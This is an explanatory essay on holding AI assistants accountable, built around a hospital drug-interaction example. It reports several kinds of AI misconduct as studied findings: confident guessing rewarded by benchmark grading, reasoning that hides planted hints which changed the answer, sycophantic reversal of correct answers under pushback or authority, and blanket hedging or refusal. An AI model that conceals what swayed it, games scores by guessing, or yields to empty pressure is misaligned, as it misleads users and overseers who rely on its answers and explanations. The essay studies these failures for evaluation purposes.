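Researchers do not yet know how much such trails help in practice. Ojewale and colleagues built working software but did not test it in an organisation. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language models and concludes that researchers have argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects.

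### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

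High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products (including many medical devices) and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The hospital's assistant would probably qualify if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, but a program that only searches guidelines might not. Web search summaries are not on the list. The article also doesn't cover evidence, so a system could log every required event without recording whether any source supported its output.

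The Act as adopted in 2024 set the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the duties have applied since the earlier date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for products. A hospital should therefore check the amended text before relying on any of these dates.

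### Tracing an output to training data

An audit trail can show which datasets went into a model, but not which documents shaped a particular sentence. That matters for answers a model gives from memory, because they originate somewhere in the training data.

One way to trace an output to its origin is to search the training data for the same words. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models, offers a tool called OLMoTrace that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that the document caused the output, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of others. The search also misses documents that make the same point in different words.

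Another approach is to estimate how a model's answer would have differed without a particular training document. Testing this directly would mean removing the document, retraining the model and comparing the answers, which is infeasible for billions of documents. *Influence functions* approximate the result mathematically, without retraining. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training). They found that influence was usually spread over many texts, and that in larger models the most influential texts tended to share the output's theme rather than its wording.

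Outsiders can rarely use either approach, because most leading developers keep their training data secret. Even a perfect trace would often help the doctor little. If ten thousand web pages each contributed slightly to the sentence about the two drugs, none of them is its source in the way a guideline would be, and nobody who wrote them has agreed to answer for it. A page can also influence a sentence without being good evidence for it.

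### What a log costs and what it cannot explain

The hospital's log will contain sensitive information, because doctors mention diagnoses and medicines in their questions. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording mainly details such as the time and the model version, and replacing the text of questions and answers with fingerprints or edited summaries. This reduces the risk but also makes the log less useful. A fingerprint can prove that a saved text is unaltered, but nobody can recover the text from it. To check the citations later, the hospital must have kept the answer and the passages behind it, because the guideline may have changed. Fingerprints also don't guarantee that predictable questions stay secret, since anyone can compute the fingerprints of likely questions and look for a match.

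The hospital would do better to keep the full text in a separate store with restricted access and a deletion date, and only its fingerprint in the permanent trail. It could then erase a patient's data without breaking the chain. Anyone reading the log can also see how individual doctors work, including who accepts the assistant's answers without opening the guideline. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such records to monitor staff. Doctors who fear being monitored may stop using the assistant for the questions they are least sure about.

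A more basic objection is that a complete log may not explain the output it records. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. The hospital might know the model version, the settings and every word of the input, and still not know why the model output "Yes". Adding the model's written reasoning would help only if that reasoning reflected how the model reached the answer.

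The objection is right about what a log contains, but the hospital can use a log to test whether the guideline affected the answer. It can rerun the question with the same model version, instructions and passages, then replace the guideline's advice with its opposite, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates, and see whether the answer changes. Because many systems vary their answers at random, it would have to repeat the test several times. If the answer stays "Yes" when the advice is reversed, the pharmacist knows that correcting the guideline will not be enough. She can run this test only while the seller keeps the old version of the model working, which a log does not ensure.

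## Stating the right confidence and declining to answer

An assistant's answer may be based on a guideline and still be more confident than the guideline justifies. Suppose the guideline rests on two small studies, neither of which included patients with kidney disease. Those studies might justify telling the doctor "The patient can probably take these two drugs together", but not the assistant's unqualified "Yes". Whoever is accountable for the claim is also accountable for how confidently the assistant stated it.

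The two sentences commit a speaker to different things. If a pharmacist says the combination is safe and the patient bleeds, she was wrong and has to withdraw the claim. If she said it was probably safe, a single bleed doesn't prove her wrong, but she has to explain why she thought bleeding unlikely and why she was no surer than that. The doctor would also act differently, perhaps ordering a blood test after three days. As Bakhshi explains in *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), Brandom holds that the strength of a commitment should match the speaker's entitlement to it. When a speaker overstates a claim, other people will use it as a premise, as when the doctor tells the patient that no blood test is necessary.

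### Calibration

One "probably" is hard to check, but a few hundred are not. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists check 200 of the assistant's answers, each with a stated confidence:

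| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The assistant is overconfident in the top two rows and well calibrated in the bottom one. Researchers often summarise such a table with the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is (100 × 5 + 60 × 10 + 40 × 0) / 200, or 5.5 percentage points. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) computes it the same way, after sorting answers into ten equal bands of confidence.

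A doctor who reads one answer cannot calculate how well the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. That calculation requires a record of many answers and their outcomes, so the hospital or the seller has to be accountable for the assistant's calibration.

### Three places to look for confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probabilities inside the network, the number it outputs when someone asks how sure it is, or how sure its wording sounds, and these can differ.

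For a one-word answer, the probability the model assigns to that word is a rough measure of its confidence, but a longer claim can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. Initial training tends to calibrate these internal probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could reduce its training error just by rescaling them.

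A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates other text, and the number may not mean what the person asking intended. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they had declined to answer. Depending on the model, they did so after only 7 to 80 per cent of such replies. Some of the other numbers probably expressed confidence in the decision to decline. In other cases, the number carries little information because it hardly changes. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) deducted points for this from four of the eight models it names. Stated confidence can also fall sharply as soon as a user objects.

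Readers mostly see only a model's wording, not its confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that reports 70 per cent confidence in each of 50 answers to trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so readers receive 15 false statements without warning. DeVilling proposes that a model state a claim without qualification only when its confidence is above 90 per cent, add a qualification between 60 and 90 per cent, and begin with its uncertainty below 60 per cent.

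### Rhetoric and grounds

Bakhshi tried to measure how far a text's wording goes beyond what its grounds support. The study compared 225 English essays: 75 by experts, 75 by non-experts, and 75 by four language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The human essays all predate ChatGPT's release. The models wrote on the experts' topics, with instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty.

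The annotation scheme covers rhetoric, signs of confidence and the way an essay ends. It lists ten rhetorical devices, including the tricolon (three parallel phrases in a row) and the rhetorical question. It divides cautious language into genuine markers, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", which limit a claim or tie it to evidence, and performed hesitancy, such as remarks about how complex a question is, which sounds cautious but does neither. A language model did the annotating. Bakhshi then computed a divergence score for each essay:

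divergence = (devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) / (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons per essay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Genuine markers per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Divergence score | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
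| Essays that end on an open question | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models' essays contained twice as much performed hesitancy as the human ones, and the four models did not differ significantly from one another. So besides being overconfident, a model can output phrases that sound modest but don't help the reader identify which claims are weak.

The study is weaker evidence about grounds. Bakhshi did not check whether any claim was true or any evidence existed, so "some studies suggest" counts as genuine even if the model invented the studies. The formula also gives genuine markers very little weight. Its denominator is 1 plus a number that averages below 0.3, so the groups' average denominators range only from about 1.18 to 1.28. Nobody systematically compared the annotations with human judgements. Bakhshi thinks the instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty probably reduced the models'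 performed hesitancy, but the instruction could just as well have prompted that hesitancy. The human authors had no such instruction.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers explain such errors in two steps.

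Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it didn't learn in initial training. One analysis predicts that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only initial training will output false dates for at least about 20 per cent of birthdays.

Later training could teach the model to decline in such cases, but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining has none. If two models can answer the same questions, but one guesses at the rest while the other declines, the one that guesses will rank higher. Of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer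 containing invented facts.

The 2026 paper reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8 per cent incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly, and declined the rest. Ordinary grading ranks o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8 per cent correct against 20.2, which shows that its earlier, lower score came from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

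The point about expected scores is arithmetic, but it does not show how much of models' guessing results from the grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate them in an experiment.

### Setting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention (declining to answer) earns 0, and a wrong answer loses points.

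The penalty follows from the threshold. If a model has a probability p of being right and an error costs L points, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

At a confidence of exactly t, answering should have the same expected score as abstaining, so t − (1 − t) × L = 0, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Solving for L gives t/(1 − t). With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score when confidence is above t and a negative one when it is below t.

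For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that answers at 60 per cent confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90 per cent confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

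Exams for people have long deducted points for errors. Kalai and colleagues build on this practice by proposing to state the penalty in each question and to use it in mainstream benchmarks, not just in special tests for hallucination (plausible but false output). Testers can then observe whether a model declines to answer more often as the penalty for errors rises, without trusting any confidence score it reports.

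A threshold also gives a forum a specific decision to question. Facts about the model don't determine what the threshold should be. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong answer about a drug interaction may do a great deal. The hospital's medicines committee could set t at 0.9 for interactions and at 0.5 for questions about where to find a form, and then defend both choices.

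Models do not yet follow such instructions well. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors, on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below the zero they would have got by always answering "I don't know".

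The researchers also tested a precaution by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary grading, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 with a stated penalty of 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a precaution that made the model more reliable.

### How current models score

The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Scores run from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a right one.

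Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a score of 67. It answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, which implies it gets about 12 per cent wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9. Artificial Analysis defines the *hallucination rate* as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct. For Fable 5.2 this is about 12/21, so when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. On Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 leaderboard, which used an earlier set of questions, the lowest rate was 17 per cent.

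GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the earlier questions, 44. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's 67 is a large advance. But higher accuracy does not always come with a lower hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 (67.2 per cent against 65.4). Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent, and the two changes cancelled out.

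A hospital would want a stricter rule. Fable 5.2's answers would score about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 with a penalty of 3, and about −29 with a penalty of 9. These estimates are rough because the model might decline more often if its instructions stated those penalties. Still, they suggest that a good score at a threshold of 0.5 does not reliably predict good performance at 0.9.

Models differ most when the right response is always to decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models could either classify each of 200 invented microbe species or answer "NA". The worst model classified 92 per cent of the invented species as if they were real, and the best, GPT-5 nano, only 0.5 per cent. The full-sized GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-5 nano, at 2.5 per cent, so declining in such cases does not require a large model.

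### A behavioural measure of epistemic honesty

Şenol and colleagues built a broader test of this kind. They call a system epistemically honest if the strength of its claims matches their justification, and they measure this only from its outputs. The test has 3,000 questions, split equally among four categories: people, places and works that do not exist; events after the model's training data ends; very obscure facts; and documents from which the researchers removed the answer.

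A program sorted each response into one of four types: abstention, hedged answer, unqualified right answer or unqualified wrong answer. The researchers also asked for the model's confidence in a separate step. From these they computed three scores:

- restraint, the share of responses that are abstentions or hedges;
- resistance to falsehood, the share of responses that are not unqualified wrong answers;
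- calibration, which is 1 minus the expected calibration error on the unqualified answers.

The overall score weights these at 30, 45 and 25 per cent because the researchers judge that an unqualified falsehood does the most harm. They accept that a hospital or a law firm might weight them differently.

The August 2026 tests covered 14 models, run without reasoning modes, search or other tools. Overall scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, and Claude models took the top four places. Models with high restraint did not reliably have high calibration. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint (0.86) but middling calibration (0.58), while GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest restraint (0.28) and the second-highest calibration (0.63). A hospital might prefer Haiku if its doctors have no time to check answers, and GPT-5.4-mini if they can use stated confidence to decide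 which answers to check.

Success in one category did not predict success in another. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on questions about invented entities but first on questions about documents with the answer removed. The hospital's assistant works from retrieved guidelines, so its buyers should test it with questions those guidelines don't answer, rather than infer its behaviour from questions about imaginary drugs.

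The sorting program is the weakest part of the study. Two people independently labelled 560 of the responses and agreed closely with each other, but the program agreed only moderately with the final human labels and was poor at recognising hedges. In this sample it understated restraint by 0.14 on average. The error was smaller for Claude models than for the others, which favoured Claude in the ranking. With the human labels, the same four Claude models still came top, and no model moved more than three places. The broad ranking therefore seems sound, but the exact scores do not deserve much weight.

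### Hedging everything

A system that adds "I may be wrong" to every sentence, or declines every difficult question, avoids responsibility about as much as one that presents guesses as fact. Some measures reward such caution. For example, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. In Şenol and colleagues' test, a model that declined everything would get full marks for restraint and resistance to falsehood, though it would have no calibration score and so no overall score.

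Şenol and colleagues checked for blanket refusal in one category by putting the missing answers back into the documents. Across 3,624 pairs of responses, the models held back in 96.6 per cent of cases when the answer was missing and answered correctly in 99.2 per cent when it was there, so they were not refusing every question. GPT-5.4-mini came twelfth of 14 overall, but an inability to read a document does not explain its poor score, because it answered all 259 questions about the restored documents correctly. The other three categories had no such control.

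The threshold rule discourages blanket abstention, since a model that declines every question scores 0, well below Fable 5.2's 67. Measuring calibration exposes blanket hedging. An assistant that states 60 per cent confidence in answers that are right 95 per cent of the time has a calibration gap of 35 points. Developers can also train models for calibration. *CalibraRL* (2026) rewards a model more for a right answer given with high confidence, and penalises a wrong answer less if it was given with low confidence. A wrong answer still loses at least 1 point, so a model cannot earn a reward for it by hedging.

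These rules still don't distinguish useful hedges from empty ones. A doctor who reads "the studies left out patients with kidney disease" knows to check for kidney disease, but "individual responses may vary" is true of every drug, so it doesn't help the doctor know what to check.

### Good averages and the patient at hand

If the assistant is right about 80 per cent of the time and labels every answer "80 per cent confident", it is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor cannot tell which fifth of its answers to distrust. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model that always outputs falsehoods and always states 0 per cent confidence, which has no calibration error.

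In practice, a well-calibrated program can still be poor at telling hallucinations from sound answers. *HalluScan* (2026) compared programs that estimate how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. The best-calibrated one had an expected calibration error of only 0.083. But given one false answer and one sound one, it would have identified the hallucination only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

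The remedy is to measure both properties for each kind of case that matters, such as common and rare pairs of drugs. Even then, a figure of 90 per cent describes a group of similar questions. The doctor can use it to decide how much checking an answer deserves but, as with the chief pharmacist's test results, cannot use it to resolve an objection about this particular patient.

### Warnings that nobody heeds

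Stated uncertainty does no good if people ignore it. Kalai and colleagues mention users who disregard low-confidence warnings, and argue that it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to show it with a low confidence number. Withholding the answer prevents a doctor, for example, from relying on it. But a score of 0 for abstaining leaves out the harm that can follow, since a doctor who gets no answer may guess or ask a less careful chatbot.

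DeVilling argues that when all of a system's outputs sound equally sure, users learn to treat them as equally authoritative. If so, wording that varies with the evidence should attract more attention than a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen. Neither paper tested this on users, and people may have other reasons for following or overriding a machine's advice. The hospital could find out by randomly choosing whether to show each low-confidence answer with a specific warning or withhold it, then comparing how often doctors open the guideline or call a pharmacist before prescribing.

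## Giving reasons, meeting challenges and withdrawing errors

A doctor who sees a low-confidence warning may type "Why?" or "Are you sure?" instead of opening the guideline, because the assistant replies at once. Experiments can test whether such replies give the real reasons for an answer, and whether the answer changes only when it should. The hospital and the seller mainly determine whether a correction then reaches other doctors.

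### An argument and an explanation

Suppose the doctor adds "The consultant thinks they're fine together" to the question about the two drugs, and the assistant answers yes. When the doctor asks why, it cites the guideline and describes how the body breaks down each drug, which may be an excellent argument. But if the assistant would have answered no when told that the consultant thought otherwise, the remark decided the answer, and the explanation leaves it out. A *faithful explanation* is a stated reason that matches what actually produced the output. The faithful explanation here, "because the consultant said so", would be a poor argument.

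Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, hold that accountability does not require a model's stated reasons to be faithful. Following Bovens, they point out that a forum judges the account an actor offers, not processes it cannot observe. They therefore treat the stated reasons as evidence for an audit even if the model produced them after the fact. When they further trained three small models on examples that broke norms of fairness, the models' stated reasons became more self-interested. A pattern in the reasons can thus reveal something about the training even if no single reason is faithful.

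They are right about whether to believe a claim. Answering for a claim requires a good argument, which counts, like a supporting citation, even if it did not produce the sentence. People, too, often find their best arguments after making up their minds. But answering for the system that produced the claim requires a faithful explanation of what swayed the assistant, because a forum needs to know this to prevent the next error. If the consultant's remark swayed the assistant, the doctor did not get an independent second opinion.

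### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

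Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. Another stated that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and another was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

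The models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79 per cent of cases, the professor's opinion in 54 per cent, and their own supposed earlier answer in 36 per cent. The lower rate for the professor's opinion is a concern for hospitals, where doctors often mention what a senior colleague thinks.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 83 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted looser acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. Differences between models within one study are therefore more informative than any single rate. Most of these models are now well behind the leading ones.

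Young's keyword search also found the hint in about 88 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 29 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. But the questions told the models to select one answer, so they may simply have had little reason to write more. A doctor who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, so the hospital's log should include the reasoning.

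*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models that answer directly. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that written reasoning can also influence an answer without the model disclosing it. The researchers inserted sentences into the models' own reasoning, such as an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name.

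### Good objections and empty ones

A responsible speaker changes a claim in response to a good objection and keeps it when the objection is empty. When a user challenges an assistant's answer about drugs, "This patient's kidneys are failing" gives the assistant a reason to reconsider. "Are you sure?" is a fair request for grounds, but it adds no information about the drugs. Research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, has mostly studied how models respond to empty objections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also covers how they respond to good ones. It defines *unsupported yielding* as abandoning a right answer when the user has supplied no new information, and *rational updating* as correcting a wrong answer once the user supplies relevant evidence.

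Suppose the hospital's pharmacists ask the assistant 100 questions, and 80 of the answers are right. They then reply "Are you sure?" to every answer. Twelve right answers turn wrong and 8 wrong ones turn right, so accuracy falls to 80 − 12 + 8 = 76 per cent. The assistant has withdrawn 8 of its 20 errors, or 40 per cent, and abandoned 12 of its 80 right answers, or 15 per cent. It is more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but accuracy still falls because four times as many answers were right as wrong to begin with.

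If p is the share of answers that are right at the start, c the share of errors corrected and a the share of sound answers abandoned, accuracy changes by

(1 − p) × c − p × a

If an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, asking "Are you sure?" raises its accuracy only if c, the rate at which it corrects wrong answers, is more than 4 times a, the rate at which it abandons right ones. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, c must be more than 19 times a. The more accurate the assistant is, the higher this ratio must be before a challenge without reasons improves its answers.

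Many studies report only a *flip rate*, the share of answers that change. In this example it is 20 per cent. A second assistant that corrected 16 errors and abandoned 4 correct answers would have the same flip rate, but its accuracy would rise to 92 per cent.

### How models respond to pushback

An early study by Philippe Laban and colleagues, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), found that models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by 17 per cent on average. Later models differ greatly in how they respond to challenges. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested three models by replying "You are wrong!" to every answer. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of its 169 right answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131. Both models also corrected 11 errors each. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 114, and expressions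 of doubt affected it more than direct contradiction.

Small models do badly both at keeping right answers and at correcting wrong ones when challenged. Under pushback, the two in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned 42 and 43 per cent of their right answers and corrected only 13 and 14 per cent of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that empty challenges lead models to abandon right answers without helping them correct wrong ones.

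The tests may be part of the problem. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which studied models of up to 8 billion parameters, found that giving way to a challenge and correcting an error look like a single tendency when replies are too short for the model to finish reasoning. When replies could be longer, the two tendencies became distinguishable, and self-correction became the larger effect in most settings. Instructing one model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

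*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), the most thorough of these studies, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. To allow for random variation, the researchers also ran every conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed anyway. In the first test, the models judged whether someone had acted wrongly in each of 240 short moral stories. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. When ten of the models were ranked by how often they changed their verdicts, the rankings for the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. A hospital that tests its assistant only with "Are you sure?" will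 therefore learn little about what happens when a doctor writes "I think they're safe".

Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems to distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to the user. When nobody objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 15 per cent of its replies. Under four of the six politely worded objections, it did so in 70 to 91 per cent, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. In one reply, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation and switched to a new, wrong value.

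Sonnet's behaviour suggests how an assistant can respond well to an empty challenge. When the doctor types "Are you sure?", the assistant has a reason to check its answer but not to change it. Going back to the guideline and showing the relevant passage serves the doctor better than just repeating "Yes".

### Pressure from above

People often support an objection with authority instead of evidence. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on correct student solutions to engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frames that hold up many roofs and bridges. A simulated student insisted that the work was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result. The models rejected correct work on between 1.6 and 50 per cent of the problems they had solved themselves, depending on the model. Yet when the work contained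 an error, every model found it at least 90 per cent of the time.

The student's objection carries some weight because an answer key is usually right, but the models could check every step themselves. The researchers did not ask the models a neutral question about the same correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) took cases that a model had diagnosed correctly and challenged each diagnosis three times. GPT-4o, now an old model, abandoned 16 per cent of its correct diagnoses when the user only asked it to verify them, and 96 per cent when a simulated chief of medicine disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 were much steadier, although GPT-4o had diagnosed more cases correctly at the start.

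A model that never gives way would pass such tests but be useless to a doctor with a good objection. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions less than any other model but also corrected the fewest errors. Grok 4.6 gave way about as rarely and corrected substantially more. So a model can resist false assertions and still accept correction, but a buyer has to measure both. The hospital would therefore need to prepare sound objections as well as empty or misleading ones.

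### What a retraction requires

A model can also discuss changing its mind without withdrawing anything. In November 2025, Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that these companions worsen mental health. Claude replied that this would warrant reconsidering its position, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the data showed severe harm. It never withdrew the claim about comfort. On Muhammad's reading of Brandom, Claude described what a speaker in its position ought to do but did not do it. This is a single exchange, and a conditional answer was reasonable because the studies were hypothetical. But the distinction between describing a withdrawal and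 making one applies equally when the evidence is real, such as a doctor's report that a patient is bleeding.

According to MacFarlane, speakers have a duty to withdraw a claim that proves untrue, however honest or careful they were, because the claim is judged from their present situation. The duty applied even to the chief pharmacist's well-researched guideline.

Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, ask which moral principles require an honest speaker to retract. In their example, a legal assistant tells a client that there are 30 days to appeal. The assistant believes this but is relying on an outdated rule, and later learns that the deadline is 15 days. An ordinary duty of honesty, which forbids saying what one does not believe, doesn't require the assistant to correct the mistake. Icard and colleagues prove this by judging each statement by what the speaker believed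 when making it. The original statement therefore remains honest, and keeping quiet adds no dishonest statement.

They therefore add a duty of *persistent honesty*. A speaker who told a hearer something violates this duty if the speaker no longer believes it, thinks the hearer still finds it credible, and has not told the hearer that it is false. They compare both duties with consequentialism, which here means choosing whatever leads to the least harm.

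| | Ordinary honesty | Persistent honesty | Consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping quiet while the client can still appeal | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keeping quiet once the deadline has passed | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

All three permit the assistant to retract in either case. Consequentialism permits silence after the deadline because the only harm in the model is a missed deadline, which a retraction can no longer prevent. In practice, a late retraction often still helps. The client could ask the court for an extension or complain about the advice, and a doctor whose patient has already swallowed the tablets can watch for bleeding. If the model included such benefits, consequentialism would often require late retractions too.

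The duty to withdraw an error begins when the speaker's beliefs change, which Icard and colleagues take as given. It is hard to say when that happens in a chatbot that gives one doctor an answer and the next doctor the opposite. It is much easier to establish when the hospital or the seller learned of an error.

### An apology in one conversation

Suppose thirty doctors have asked the assistant about the two drugs, and it told all of them that patients can take both. One reports that a patient is bleeding, and the assistant outputs, "I apologise for my mistake. Patients should not take these drugs together." The other twenty-nine doctors don't receive this correction. The guideline is still in the collection and the model is the same, so the next doctor to ask may well get the old answer. Even the doctor who complained has only weak evidence that the original answer was wrong, because the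 assistant might have output the same apology if the answer had been right.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots cannot truly apologise. They start with Nick Smith's description of the weightiest kind of apology, in which the wrongdoer acknowledges the facts, accepts blame, feels regret and commits to reform. At the other extreme is a bank's recorded message saying sorry for the wait. Chatbot apologies sound more personal than the recording, but they argue that these apologies are closer to it than to the kind Smith describes. When one author opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that an earlier answer had cost $130, Copilot said that it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been.

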